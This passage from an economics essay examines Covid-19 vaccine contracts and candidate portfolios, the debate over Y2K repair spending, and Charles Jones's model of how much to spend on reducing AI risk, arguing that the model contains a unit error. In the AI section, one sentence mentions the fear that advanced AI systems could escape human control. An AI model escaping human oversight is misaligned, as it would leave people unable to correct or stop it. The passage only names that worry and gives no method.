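| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | 2.1 | Yes | Authorised in February |
| AstraZeneca | 1.6 | Yes | Early results from final trials, no application |
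| Novavax | 1.6 | Yes | Results from a British trial, no application |

Another $1.5 billion went on extra factory capacity, supplies such as syringes and vials, and distribution.

The three companies without an authorised vaccine accounted for $5.4 billion, just over a quarter of the total. Not all of this was lost, because the government could end these contracts early and pay mainly for completed work, and other countries were already using AstraZeneca's vaccine on a large scale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Novavax's vaccine in July 2022 but never authorised AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's.

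Australia agreed to pay $1 billion, at its own risk, for 51 million doses of a vaccine from the University of Queensland. The developers abandoned it during trials because it produced antibodies that caused false positives on HIV tests. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, knew of no other heavily funded candidate that had definitely failed by January 2021.

### Who carried the risk

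Pfizer's contract left the risk of failure with the company. The government agreed to pay $19.50 a dose for 100 million doses, but only after the FDA had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. The other five companies received payments as they met milestones. Moderna got $430 million for trials and other development, then a contract for 100 million doses at $12.25 each, with a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021. The government also had an option to buy up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each.

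Ahuja and her co-authors, some of whom advised on vaccine purchasing in 2020, argue that buyers in a pandemic should mostly pay for factories directly. Suppose a factory costs 100. A company with a 20 per cent chance of success will build it before the trial results only if the buyer promises at least 500 for a working vaccine. A company with a 50 per cent chance would build for a promise of 200. A buyer who cannot tell the companies apart has to offer both of them 500, and would pay 350 on average. Reimbursing both companies for their factories would cost 200.

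Full reimbursement would attract even companies with no realistic chance of developing a vaccine. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend covering only part of a company's costs and adding a bonus if its vaccine succeeds. Pfizer built factories at its own risk, but not enough to supply the world in 2021.

A contract for a fixed number of doses can also reward slow delivery. The company earns the same whether it fills the order in six months with a large factory or in two years with a small one, and the small one is cheaper. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, therefore advise buyers to pay for production capacity as well as doses.

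### One at a time or all at once

Testing candidates one at a time is usually cheaper, as with staged synfuel research, because the funder can stop once it has an answer. Suppose five vaccines each have a 20 per cent chance of working, and each costs $2 billion and takes six months to test. A government that tests them in turn and stops at the first success would pay for an average of 3.4 tests, saving about $3.3 billion compared with testing all five at once, with the same chance of finding a working vaccine.

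Testing the candidates in turn saves money but takes longer. If one of the five works, it arrives on average about nine months later than if the government had tested them together. Testing in turn is therefore better only if a month's delay costs less than about $520 million. Castillo and colleagues put the worldwide harm from Covid-19 at $1 trillion a month, nearly 2,000 times as much.

Building a factory before the results come in involves a similar comparison. If the vaccine works, the buyer needs the factory anyway, so building early wastes money only if the vaccine fails. Let p be the chance of success, F the cost of the factory, T the number of months saved and H the harm that a vaccine would prevent each month. Ignoring interest, and assuming no other vaccine is available, the buyer should build early if

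p × T × H > (1 − p) × F

For a vaccine candidate with a 20 per cent chance of success, building a $1 billion factory early to save three months is worthwhile if the vaccine would prevent more than $1.3 billion of harm a month.

### When candidates fail together

If n candidates each have a chance p of working, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

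If each candidate has a 20 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, five candidates give a 67 per cent chance of at least one success and ten give 89 per cent. But vaccines on the same platform can share a fatal problem, and then extra candidates add much less. Suppose each platform has a 50 per cent chance of being unsuitable, which would make every vaccine based on it fail. If the platform is suitable, each vaccine has a 40 per cent chance. Each candidate still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success now depends on how the buyer spreads the candidates across platforms.

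| Number of candidates | Independent failures | All on one platform | Spread evenly over five platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 per cent | 46 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 10 | 89 per cent | 50 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 20 | 99 per cent | 50 per cent | 94 per cent |

Increasing the number of candidates on one platform from ten to twenty barely raises the chance that any of them succeeds, because the remaining risk is that the platform itself fails.

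Ahuja and her colleagues used a more detailed version of this idea in their August 2020 model, where a candidate succeeded only if it avoided problems at four levels. The chance that Covid-19 vaccines were feasible at all was 0.9. The chance that a platform worked was 0.8 for established methods and 0.6 for mRNA, a new technology that instructs the body to make a fragment of the virus. Each subcategory of a platform had a 0.8 chance of working. A candidate's own chance ranged from 0.14 before human trials to 0.5 in the last phase. An mRNA vaccine in final trials therefore had a 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 chance of success, or about 0.22.

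With these figures, six mRNA vaccines in final trials, all in one subcategory, would have had a 43 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Splitting the six into two mRNA vaccines and two on each of two established platforms would have raised the chance to 74 per cent. Operation Warp Speed's six candidates had the same split across three platforms, but several were at an earlier stage, so their combined chance was below 74 per cent.

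The first two vaccines that the FDA authorised used mRNA, which had a lower estimated chance of working in the model than the older platforms. A government that had funded only the platform with the highest estimated chance would not have funded either vaccine.

### The next candidate against a month's delay

The nth independent candidate matters only if all the earlier ones fail, so it raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. At 20 per cent each, the fifth candidate adds 8 percentage points, the tenth adds 2.7 and the twentieth adds 0.3. If each candidate costs c, the next one is worth funding as long as

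p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × T × H > c

If each candidate costs $2 billion and a success saves three months, a government should fund five when a month's delay costs $10 billion, 16 when it costs $100 billion and 26 when it costs $1 trillion. Each tenfold increase in the cost of delay justifies only about ten more candidates. If all the candidates share one platform, as in the table, the number at $100 billion a month falls from 16 to seven.

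This simple rule counts only the first success. In a pandemic, further successes are also valuable, because more factories can then supply usable vaccine.

### Twenty-seven candidates for the United States

Ahuja and colleagues include that extra supply in their model. They value earlier vaccination using each country's economic losses and deaths, with a value of a statistical life of $7 million for the United States. In the model, the buyer chooses how much capacity to install for each candidate before the trials end.

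In the main case, which assumes that early investment saves three months, the best portfolio for the United States had 27 candidates. Together they could have produced 462 million courses a month, more than enough for the whole country, where a course is the doses one person needs. But only 21 per cent of that capacity was expected to produce a successful vaccine, so almost four times as much would have gone to failures as to successes. The plan would have cost about $55 billion, or $170 a person, for an expected benefit of $923 a person.

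With half the budget, the best portfolio had 18 candidates and kept 84 per cent of the benefit. The second half of the budget was worth spending, since it cost $85 a person and added $148 a person in benefits. The best number of candidates was 30 if early investment saved six months, and 12 if capacity cost four times as much. Chile's best portfolio had 12 candidates, while low-income countries would have backed one or two on average.

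The authors also tested a stronger tendency for similar candidates to fail together, and the number of candidates for the United States rose from 27 to 30 because the buyer diversified more. But this test seems to have changed more than the correlation, because it doubled each subcategory's chance of failure and halved each candidate's own. For a vaccine in final trials, this raises the combined chance of success at those two levels from 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. For a vaccine not yet in human trials, it rises from 0.11 to 0.34. Some of the added candidates may have been included only because their odds improved.

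The United States backed six companies, and three had authorised vaccines within a year. Ahuja and her co-authors accept that this may have been luck, or that they underestimated the candidates' odds of success or the correlation between their outcomes. In hindsight, extra capacity for the vaccines that worked mattered more than extra candidates.

### The value of capacity

Castillo and colleagues estimated the value of that capacity in *Science* in early 2021. They started from an International Monetary Fund estimate that the pandemic was reducing world output by $500 billion a month, and doubled it to include damage to health and education. In their model, vaccinating the first quarter of a country's population removes 40 to 60 per cent of its losses, because the people at greatest risk go first, and vaccinating 70 per cent removes them all. They counted benefits over 24 months.

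| World capacity, billion courses a year | Benefit, $ trillion | Months until 70 per cent of the world has the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 66 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 34 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 23 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 18 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 14 |

The main estimate, for three billion courses, is over $5,800 per course. A further billion courses of annual capacity would have been worth $989 billion if ready in April 2021, or $576 billion if ready in July. This works out to $576 to $989 per course, when buyers were paying $6 to $40. A company's revenue was a small fraction of the benefit to everyone else, so companies had too little reason to build more factories without public money.

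In the *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), Castillo and colleagues assume instead that every vaccination is equally valuable. The benefit of three billion courses falls only to $15.6 trillion, and the value of an extra billion in April rises to $1.4 trillion. The figure of three billion was optimistic, since factories were then producing 0.5 to 0.7 billion courses a year. The model also assumes that, without vaccines, the pandemic would have kept costing $1 trillion a month for two years, and that vaccinating 70 per cent of people would end the harm completely. The later spread of new variants in highly vaccinated countries makes the second assumption look too strong.

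The $17.4 trillion also doesn't measure the value of paying early, because it compares having vaccines with having none. Without early public money, companies would still have built factories once their vaccines were shown to work. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that the capacity countries installed before approval was worth $1.6 trillion to the world and $390 billion to the United States, compared with installing none until after approval. The American figure is almost 20 times what the government had committed by March 2021. Even these estimates may overstate the effect of public money, since Pfizer built its factories at its own risk.

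They calculate that the full recommended investment would have let the United States finish vaccinating in March 2021 instead of July, adding $167 billion in benefits. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), Tabarrok, a co-author, complains that governments spent trillions on fiscal support and perhaps $20 billion on vaccines.

All these estimates depend on whether money could create new capacity. Some industry experts believed that companies could build only a limited amount in the time available, regardless of funding. If so, a country that ordered more would mostly have got its doses sooner by making other countries wait longer. Ahuja and her co-authors find that the world's net benefit is roughly twice as large if supply can expand easily. They note that capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded early forecasts, which suggests that it could expand substantially.

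### Surplus doses

By 1 April 2021 the American government had bought 1.2 billion doses for about 265 million adults, who needed at most 530 million. Pfizer and Moderna alone had contracts for 600 million.

Buying several vaccine candidates at once often produces a surplus, because each order has to be large enough to be useful if the others fail. If a government orders enough for everyone from each of five companies, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least two succeed and the country has at least twice the doses it needs. The extra doses are wasteful only in hindsight, because the government could not know which vaccines would work when it ordered them.

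That defence is weaker for orders placed after the first vaccines had succeeded. In February 2021, two months after the FDA authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, the government bought another 200 million doses from the two companies. It could no longer justify these orders by the risk that every trial would fail. It had other reasons to buy more, such as new variants, possible boosters and factory problems. Pfizer, for instance, had delivered only half the doses it originally projected for 2020.

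Spare American doses could also have been valuable in other countries. Nine months after regulators approved the first vaccines, fewer than half of the world's people, and only 8 per cent of people in Africa, had received one.

Production was not the only limit in the first months, and making doses faster saves few lives if clinics cannot use them. GAO found that states often did not know how many doses they would receive or when. By 27 March the federal government had distributed 180.6 million doses, and health workers had reported giving 147.8 million.

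### A certain need and a quick test

Funding several vaccine candidates at once suited Covid-19 because a vaccine was certain to be needed. The disease was killing about 300,000 people a month by January 2021. If there had been only a one-in-ten chance of needing a vaccine, an expected harm of $100 billion a month would have fallen to $10 billion, and the number of candidates worth funding in the earlier example would have dropped from 16 to five.

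Success was also easy to measure. Researchers could compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and the FDA required clear evidence from at least one large trial. Without such a test, a funder may have to keep paying for every candidate because it cannot tell which ones have failed.

The trials also gave results quickly. Moderna received its production contract in August 2020 and its authorisation in December. Slower trials would have made testing candidates one at a time take even longer, but they would also have made testing them in parallel more expensive, because governments would have funded the candidates that failed for longer.

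Earlier research helped make this speed possible. In 2013 an American defence research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA platform. Ahuja and her colleagues recommend paying up front mainly for factories, whose costs are fairly predictable. When the main problem is research, it is harder for a buyer to estimate the cost or judge which work to support, so promising to pay for success may be better.

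### The cancelled mRNA projects

On 5 August 2025 HHS announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, at its agency for developing defences against pandemics and biological attacks. The projects were a mix of existing contracts and proposals not yet funded. In May the department had revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) notes that other mRNA projects at the department could continue.

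The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to move the money to vaccines that he said were safer and would remain effective as viruses mutate. The department gave whole-virus vaccines as an example.

Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist in Philadelphia, told AJMC that the decision was "just wrong" and called mRNA vaccines "remarkably safe and effective". In the same article, Peter Hotez warned that the government might no longer reliably support medical innovation. Jerome Adams, a former surgeon general, predicted that the decision would lead to deaths (BioPharm International, 2025). *HHS Announces Wind-Down of mRNA Vaccine Development Activities* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2025) cites CNN's point that the vaccines protect against severe disease and death. Kennedy's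 argument about infections does not refute this, because a vaccine can be valuable for preventing deaths even if many vaccinated people still catch the virus.

HHS allowed some contracts in their final stages to continue "to preserve prior taxpayer investment". That investment is a sunk cost, so a better reason would be that finishing the work costs little compared with the value of the information it could provide.

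The main harm from dropping a fast platform is probably delay in the next pandemic. The Dispatch's *The Latest in the Global Race for a COVID Vaccine* explained in 2020 that vaccines made from inactivated viruses have a longer record but take more time to develop and mass-produce. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a pandemic in which each month's delay costs the United States $100 billion. The $500 million of mRNA projects would be worth funding if they had more than a one-in-ten chance of bringing a vaccine forward by a month. Because HHS planned to spend the money on other vaccines, it also needed to show that those would save more time or prevent more illness, but its announcement contains no estimate of either.

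## The year 2000 computer repairs: spending to prevent a harm that did not occur

In the late 1990s, governments and firms repaired computers that might fail on 1 January 2000, a problem known as Y2K or the millennium bug. They spent far more on this than governments later spent on Covid-19 vaccines. Covid-19 was already killing people when governments paid for vaccines, whereas the harm from Y2K had not begun when the repairs were made, and most of it never occurred.

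### Two digits for the year

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of each year. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, programmers expected owners to replace the equipment and software before this caused trouble. But much of the old software was still running in the 1990s. A program that read 00 as 1900 might treat a new bill as a century overdue. People also worried about embedded systems, the chips inside equipment such as lifts, power stations and hospital machines, because nobody knew which ones depended on the date.

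The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), gives an official estimate that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem, while one consultancy put the figure as high as $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $200 billion, for private organisations alone, to $500 billion.

No country suffered a serious breakdown. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the Department of Defense could not process data from one of its intelligence satellite systems, which returned to full service on 3 January. The Senate Special Committee lists 800 slot machines that shut down in Delaware, a fault that cut output at a Ukrainian nuclear plant by 45 per cent, and a boiler pump failure that left 8,900 people in Russia without heat. The committee could not check these reports or confirm that the date change had caused every failure.

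The list is probably also incomplete. On an official international website, 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents there. The committee's chairman said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

### Two explanations for a quiet night

Either the repairs prevented serious computer failures at the start of 2000, or the danger was overstated and much of the money was wasted. The absence of such failures in a country that had repaired its computers is almost no help in deciding which is true. Suppose the chance of avoiding serious failures was 90 per cent if the danger was serious and the repairs were good, and 99 per cent if the danger was small. Seeing no serious failures should then raise an observer's odds that the danger was small by a factor of only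 1.1.

In a country that had repaired nothing, the chance of avoiding major computer failures at the start of 2000 might be 10 per cent if the danger was serious and 99 per cent if it was small. The absence of such failures there should raise the odds that the danger was small by a factor of about 10. The benefit of prevention is the difference between the harm with it and the harm without it, and the best evidence about the harm without it comes from places that made few repairs.

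### Countries and firms that did little

The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) relied heavily on such comparisons in *The Y2K scare* and concluded that most of the money spent specifically on year 2000 repairs was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999. The country repaired only critical systems, and most campaigners thought the repairs inadequate. A British group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year.

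The Senate Special Committee reports that in Italy computers failed at courthouses in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari lost its 1999 data, and 20 small towns had problems. But this does not look much worse than what happened in Britain, which had prepared far more thoroughly. Surveys there suggested that about 5 per cent of private firms had computer failures.

Small American firms provide a similar comparison. The government had worried that many of the country's 23 million small businesses were not ready, but few of them reported failures. In surveys before the new year, over 70 per cent of companies said they had already had date problems, but the public had noticed almost none of these problems. Quiggin infers that most small firms successfully used "fix on failure", waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it.

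Defenders of the repairs reply that late starters did more than their spending suggests. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reports that repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. Better tools later cut this to a few cents. At three cents a line, repairing a program of 500,000 lines would cost $15,000 instead of at least $500,000. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign sites, and that many organisations simply set their clocks back or kept extra staff on duty. If such measures gave Italy a 50 per cent chance of avoiding major failures that night even if the danger was serious, the lack of major failures should only double the odds that the danger was not serious.

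Quiggin finds these replies unconvincing. Italy had many computers, and countries with older machines should have had more trouble. He also doubts that shared information could have helped so much if engineers really had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. If it did help, he asks why Australia didn't copy Italy.

Some of the extra spending was needed to develop the tools and find out which equipment was safe. As with early solar panels, those who paid first lowered costs for everyone else, and waiting was riskiest for the countries most dependent on computers. But this does not explain all the extra spending. The Cooperation Center's index of national spending runs from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The Center attributes the gap partly to greater dependence on computers, but the index already adjusts for the number of automated systems. Later starts and hidden costs may explain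 some of the rest, but it is hard to believe that spending 159 times as much mostly bought extra safety.

### Faults found during repairs

The repair teams found real faults. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the Ministry of Defence identified over 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical. It found that 35 per cent needed fixing and 18 per cent needed major work.

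These figures do not show how much harm the repairs prevented, because a fault may only cause a system to print the wrong date. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that "failure" of embedded chips often meant incorrect management information, not an interruption of service. The center complained that people too often forgot to ask "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready.

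The UK government estimated the consequences of failure for the Inland Revenue, then Britain's tax authority. Repairs cost £30 million, and dealing with a failure of the main tax collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper figure, the repairs were worthwhile if the failure they prevented had more than a 10 per cent chance of happening. The chance seems likely to have been that high for systems that depend on dates throughout.

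Failures in unrepaired systems are more direct evidence that the fault was real. By mid-February 2000, companies processing claims for Medicare, the American health programme for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. GAO reports that officials traced most of them to providers that had not upgraded their systems. Some shops that had not installed a free software update charged customers twice, and a small trucking firm in Portland lost access to all its accounts. In these cases, however, people could correct the results.

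Evidence was also available before the new year. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur in 1999, yet nobody had reported a critical failure. This was good evidence against hundreds of critical failures in 2000, but Quiggin goes too far in arguing that the best estimate was zero even without further repairs. If critical failures were independent and followed Gartner's timing, seeing none in 1999 would still be consistent with an expected number of up to three that year, and so up to about six later.

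### What the official reviews defend

The strongest official argument for the spending rests on what people knew at the time. The Senate Special Committee judged the spending necessary because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that doing less was too dangerous. Forecasters then expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail. At that rate, a factory with 1,000 chips would have had 20 to 30 failures, and nobody could be sure which would matter.

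By the last quarter of 1999, testing had reduced the predicted failure rate to 0.001 per cent, or one failure for every hundred such factories. Most of the money had presumably been spent by then, but a small random sample would have shown much earlier that the forecast was wrong. If 2 per cent of chips were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 200 independently chosen chips would be under 2 per cent. Chips of the same design fail together, so a real test would need to cover many designs. It would still have cost very little compared with checking everything, and failing to do it early was probably wasteful even given what was known at the time.

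The reviews also count benefits that do not depend on whether the danger was real. Organisations listed all their computer systems, often for the first time, and one British customs region then cut its local administrative systems by almost 60 per cent. Some firms bought new equipment earlier than planned. At a 3.5 per cent discount rate, buying a £100 computer two years early costs about £7 extra, so counting the full price as spending on the date problem overstates the cost of prevention.

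Some of the spending may also have prevented panic. The Canberra Times article *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes official advice that the greatest immediate threat appeared to be a loss of business and consumer confidence. Repairs and published test results could reassure people, but the campaigns to promote repairs also implied that there was something to fear.

None of this is a full comparison of costs and benefits. Most of the bodies that praised the effort had helped to run or promote it, and Australia's official review of its programme was 17 pages long. Quiggin had publicly criticised the repairs in 1999, so he was also defending an earlier position.

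### Fix in advance or fix on failure

Let A be the cost of checking and repairing a system in advance, R the cost of repairing it after it fails, and D the damage in the meantime. Let q be the chance that it fails if nobody touches it, and s the chance that it fails after the advance repair, perhaps because the repair introduced a new fault. Advance repair is cheaper if

A < (q − s) × (D + R)

Suppose A is 10, R is 5, q is 0.3 and s is 0.05. Advance repair is then worthwhile if a failure would cause damage of more than 35. If q is only 0.06, the damage must exceed 995. If q is below 0.05, the repair makes failure more likely and would not be worth doing even if it were free. Some repairs did introduce new faults. In Manatee County, Florida, 20,000 customers received their utility bills a month late because of changes intended as year 2000 fixes.

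The damage depends mainly on whether people can put things right afterwards, as these cases from GAO and the Senate committee show.

| System | What went wrong | Could people put it right afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility bills in Knoxville | Hundreds showed payment dates in 1900 or 2099 | Yes, by sending new bills |
| Tissue processor in a veterans' hospital | Would not accept the year 2000 in automatic mode | Yes, staff could run it by hand |
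| Court records in Bari | The system erased data from 1999 | Only with a backup copy |
| Airport warnings of dangerous wind changes | Failed at eight sites for about two hours | Not if a plane had crashed in that time |

Even a dangerous system may not need advance repair if it fails safely. Quiggin cites barriers at railway crossings, which drop shut when they lose power. A backup that relies on the same faulty date does not provide this protection.

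Fixing on failure also works badly when many systems fail at once. If 100 systems fail on the same morning and five engineers can each repair one a day, the average system stays broken for more than ten days. If the failures are spread over a year, the same engineers can start on almost all of them immediately. Gartner expected date problems to continue for several years, which favoured waiting for ordinary office software to fail before fixing it, but hospitals and power companies had less reason to rely on that forecast.

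The two sides disagree less about this than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin supported a vigorous effort on the few systems that had to work continuously, and the Cooperation Center praised countries for repairing critical services first and leaving lesser problems for later. In *Y2K*, written 25 years afterwards, Quiggin recalls serving on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no systems that depended critically on dates. The official advice it received included checking the microwave ovens. Repairing critical systems was probably a good use of money, but much of the checking of less important systems probably was not. Without a breakdown of spending by type of system, nobody can say how much of the $100 billion went to each.

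### Blame before the date and neglect before that

Officials who recommended fixing systems only after they failed could expect little reward for saving money, but would be blamed if something broke. It was safe for them to recommend repairing everything in advance, because if nothing failed, the repairs would seem to have worked. Suppose a repair costs an agency 10 and removes a 1% chance of losing 100. The expected benefit is only 1, but an official who doesn't personally pay the 10 will still want to approve the repair to avoid blame.

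The risk of lawsuits made this worse. Quiggin thinks American juries would almost certainly have punished an organisation that had skipped the repairs and then broken down. He suggests this is one reason English-speaking countries, which rely more on such lawsuits, spent so heavily. Congress passed a law to discourage frivolous claims in July 1999, less than six months before the year 2000.

At first, organizations spent too little on repairs. Programmers had known about the fault since at least the 1980s, when they could have corrected it cheaply while rewriting software for other reasons. One programmer who replied to Quiggin's later article remembers that developers did nothing about it even during major overhauls. A manager who paid for four-digit years in 1985 would have had higher costs immediately and no visible benefit for 15 years, and might have left the job by then.

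Successful prevention can also make the next programme harder to fund, because people who see no harm conclude that there was no danger. The International Y2K Cooperation Center says that second-guessing by outsiders became the main issue national coordinators faced after the new year. Outcome bias probably contributed, although some of the criticism was justified.

Which pressure dominates seems to depend on how close and well known the danger is. The year 2000 problem had a fixed date that everyone knew, so fear of blame eventually overcame neglect. When a danger has no date, officials can keep postponing the work, and each will probably be right that nothing will happen before they leave office.

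### What to record while the work is going on

A prevention programme can collect much better evidence than the absence of failures when the date changes. When engineers find a fault, they can run an unrepaired copy of the system with its clock set forward and record whether the fault stops a service or only misprints a date. They should also record how long a repair would have taken after a failure.

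Where failures would be harmless and reversible, managers can leave a random sample of systems unrepaired. If 300 unrepaired office systems have no serious failures, the true rate of serious failure is probably below 1 per cent, and there is little reason to pay to repair thousands more. Leaving dialysis machines unrepaired could endanger patients, but a test on copies can provide similar information without that risk.

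Governments could have used Gartner's prediction for 1999 as a stage gate by announcing how few failures would lead them to stop checking minor systems. They could also have funded a team to argue against the programme. Quiggin suggests something similar, modelled on the Catholic Church's former "devil's advocate", who collected evidence against proposed saints.

Someone also has to collect failure reports afterwards, preferably in confidence, since companies have no reason to publish their own mistakes. Each report should include whether the failed system had been repaired. The accounts should separate the cost of repairs from the cost of upgrades that would have happened anyway.

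Governments measured the progress of repairs carefully. In the United States, the share of critical federal systems that were ready rose from 21 per cent in May 1997 to 99.9 per cent in December 1999. Britain published independent ratings, and the water industry's rating improved from amber in October 1998 to blue, which meant ready, by June 1999. These figures show how much of the work was finished, but they would have been the same whether the danger was large or small.

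## How much to spend on AI safety: Charles Jones's calculation

Engineers repairing computers for the year 2000 knew the date of the danger and could test copies of their systems for failures. Governments have neither advantage with the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Some researchers fear that people will use these systems to make weapons, such as a new virus, or that the systems themselves will escape human control. No such disaster has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past records.

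Frontier AI safety spending pays for work to find, measure or reduce severe risks from the most capable AI systems. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much of this spending ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify. In most of the cases he considers, it justifies the United States spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, and his average is above 8 per cent. The first step of his argument is sound, but the model that follows appears to contain an error that makes these percentages much too high. Large spending can still pass a cost-benefit test if the risk is high enough or the spending reduces it effectively enough.

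### What removing a 1 per cent risk is worth

American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000). If the country has 20 years to remove the risk, it could spend $5,000 per person each year, or between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5 per cent.

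The calculation counts only people alive today, so it does not depend on any view about future generations. It gives an upper limit on spending. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth at most $10,000 a person, or about 0.6 per cent of GDP a year over 20 years. If a cheaper programme would achieve the same, the government should choose that one.

The $10 million figure is also based on much smaller risks. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of dying may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a one-in-100 risk. Jones's model partly accounts for this, because each further dollar people give up reduces their wellbeing more than the last.

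### How the model works

In the model, one average person stands for the whole population. The first period lasts T years, ten in the main case. During it the person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period humanity dies out with probability δ(x). Otherwise the person goes on to enjoy the rest of life, which has a value of V. The person chooses x to maximise

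u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here β discounts the future at about 1 per cent a year, and u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) / (1 − θ)

Jones sets θ at 2, so a 1 per cent rise in consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by about 2 per cent. The constant ū adjusts the overall value of being alive.

Spending lowers the risk along a curve that gradually flattens:

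δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove. The speed at which spending lowers the risk, α, depends on ξ, a guess at the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 per cent, and φ and ξ are both one half. In slides he presented in August 2025, Jones put this more simply, saying that spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

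The best amount is the one at which the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in safety:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage fall in risk from 1 per cent more spending, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so v is roughly 180. With what he considers low values for the other two, 0.01 for η and 1 per cent for δ, Jones gets 1.8 per cent of GDP.

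### The published results

Solving the model in full gives much larger amounts. Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others at their main values.

| Change from the main case | Best spending, per cent of GDP a year | Risk that remains, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 per cent | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2 per cent | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
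| A year's GDP removes 20 per cent of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 per cent of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

More effective spending can lower the best amount, because the country needs less money to remove most of the risk it can remove.

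Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges he considered reasonable. The initial risk, for example, could be anything from 0 to 2 per cent, with every value equally likely. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across the runs, and it was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of them. When he allowed risks of up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent.

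In 33 per cent of the original runs the best amount was zero. This happens when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth, which is roughly when

ξ × T × W < 1

W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 and the country should spend. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent, the left side would be 0.3 and the country should spend nothing.

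### A mismatch between years and decades

The main result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so by the standard Jones starts from, nobody should pay $134,000 for it.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures income and spending in ten-year periods, so one unit of consumption in the model is ten years' worth. But he enters the value of life in years of consumption, as 180 before an adjustment for age, when it should be 18 in ten-year units. A life in the model is therefore worth ten times the $10 million he intends. These figures come from the March 2025 version, and he described the same results to Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school.

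With consistent units, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing, and the left side of that condition falls from 3 to 0.3 in the main case. A more exact calculation gives a return of about 42 cents on the first dollar, so the best amount to spend is zero.

The correction changes the best amount of spending just as dividing the risk by ten would. Each published result for a ten-year period therefore still holds, but for a risk ten times as large. The next table uses this to vary the two weakest inputs, the risk and the effectiveness of spending. Its last three columns give the best annual spending as a percentage of GDP, for three guesses about the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove.

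| Initial risk in the published model | Initial risk with consistent units | Removes 20 per cent | Removes 50 per cent | Removes 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 per cent | 2 per cent | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 per cent | 5 per cent | 0 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
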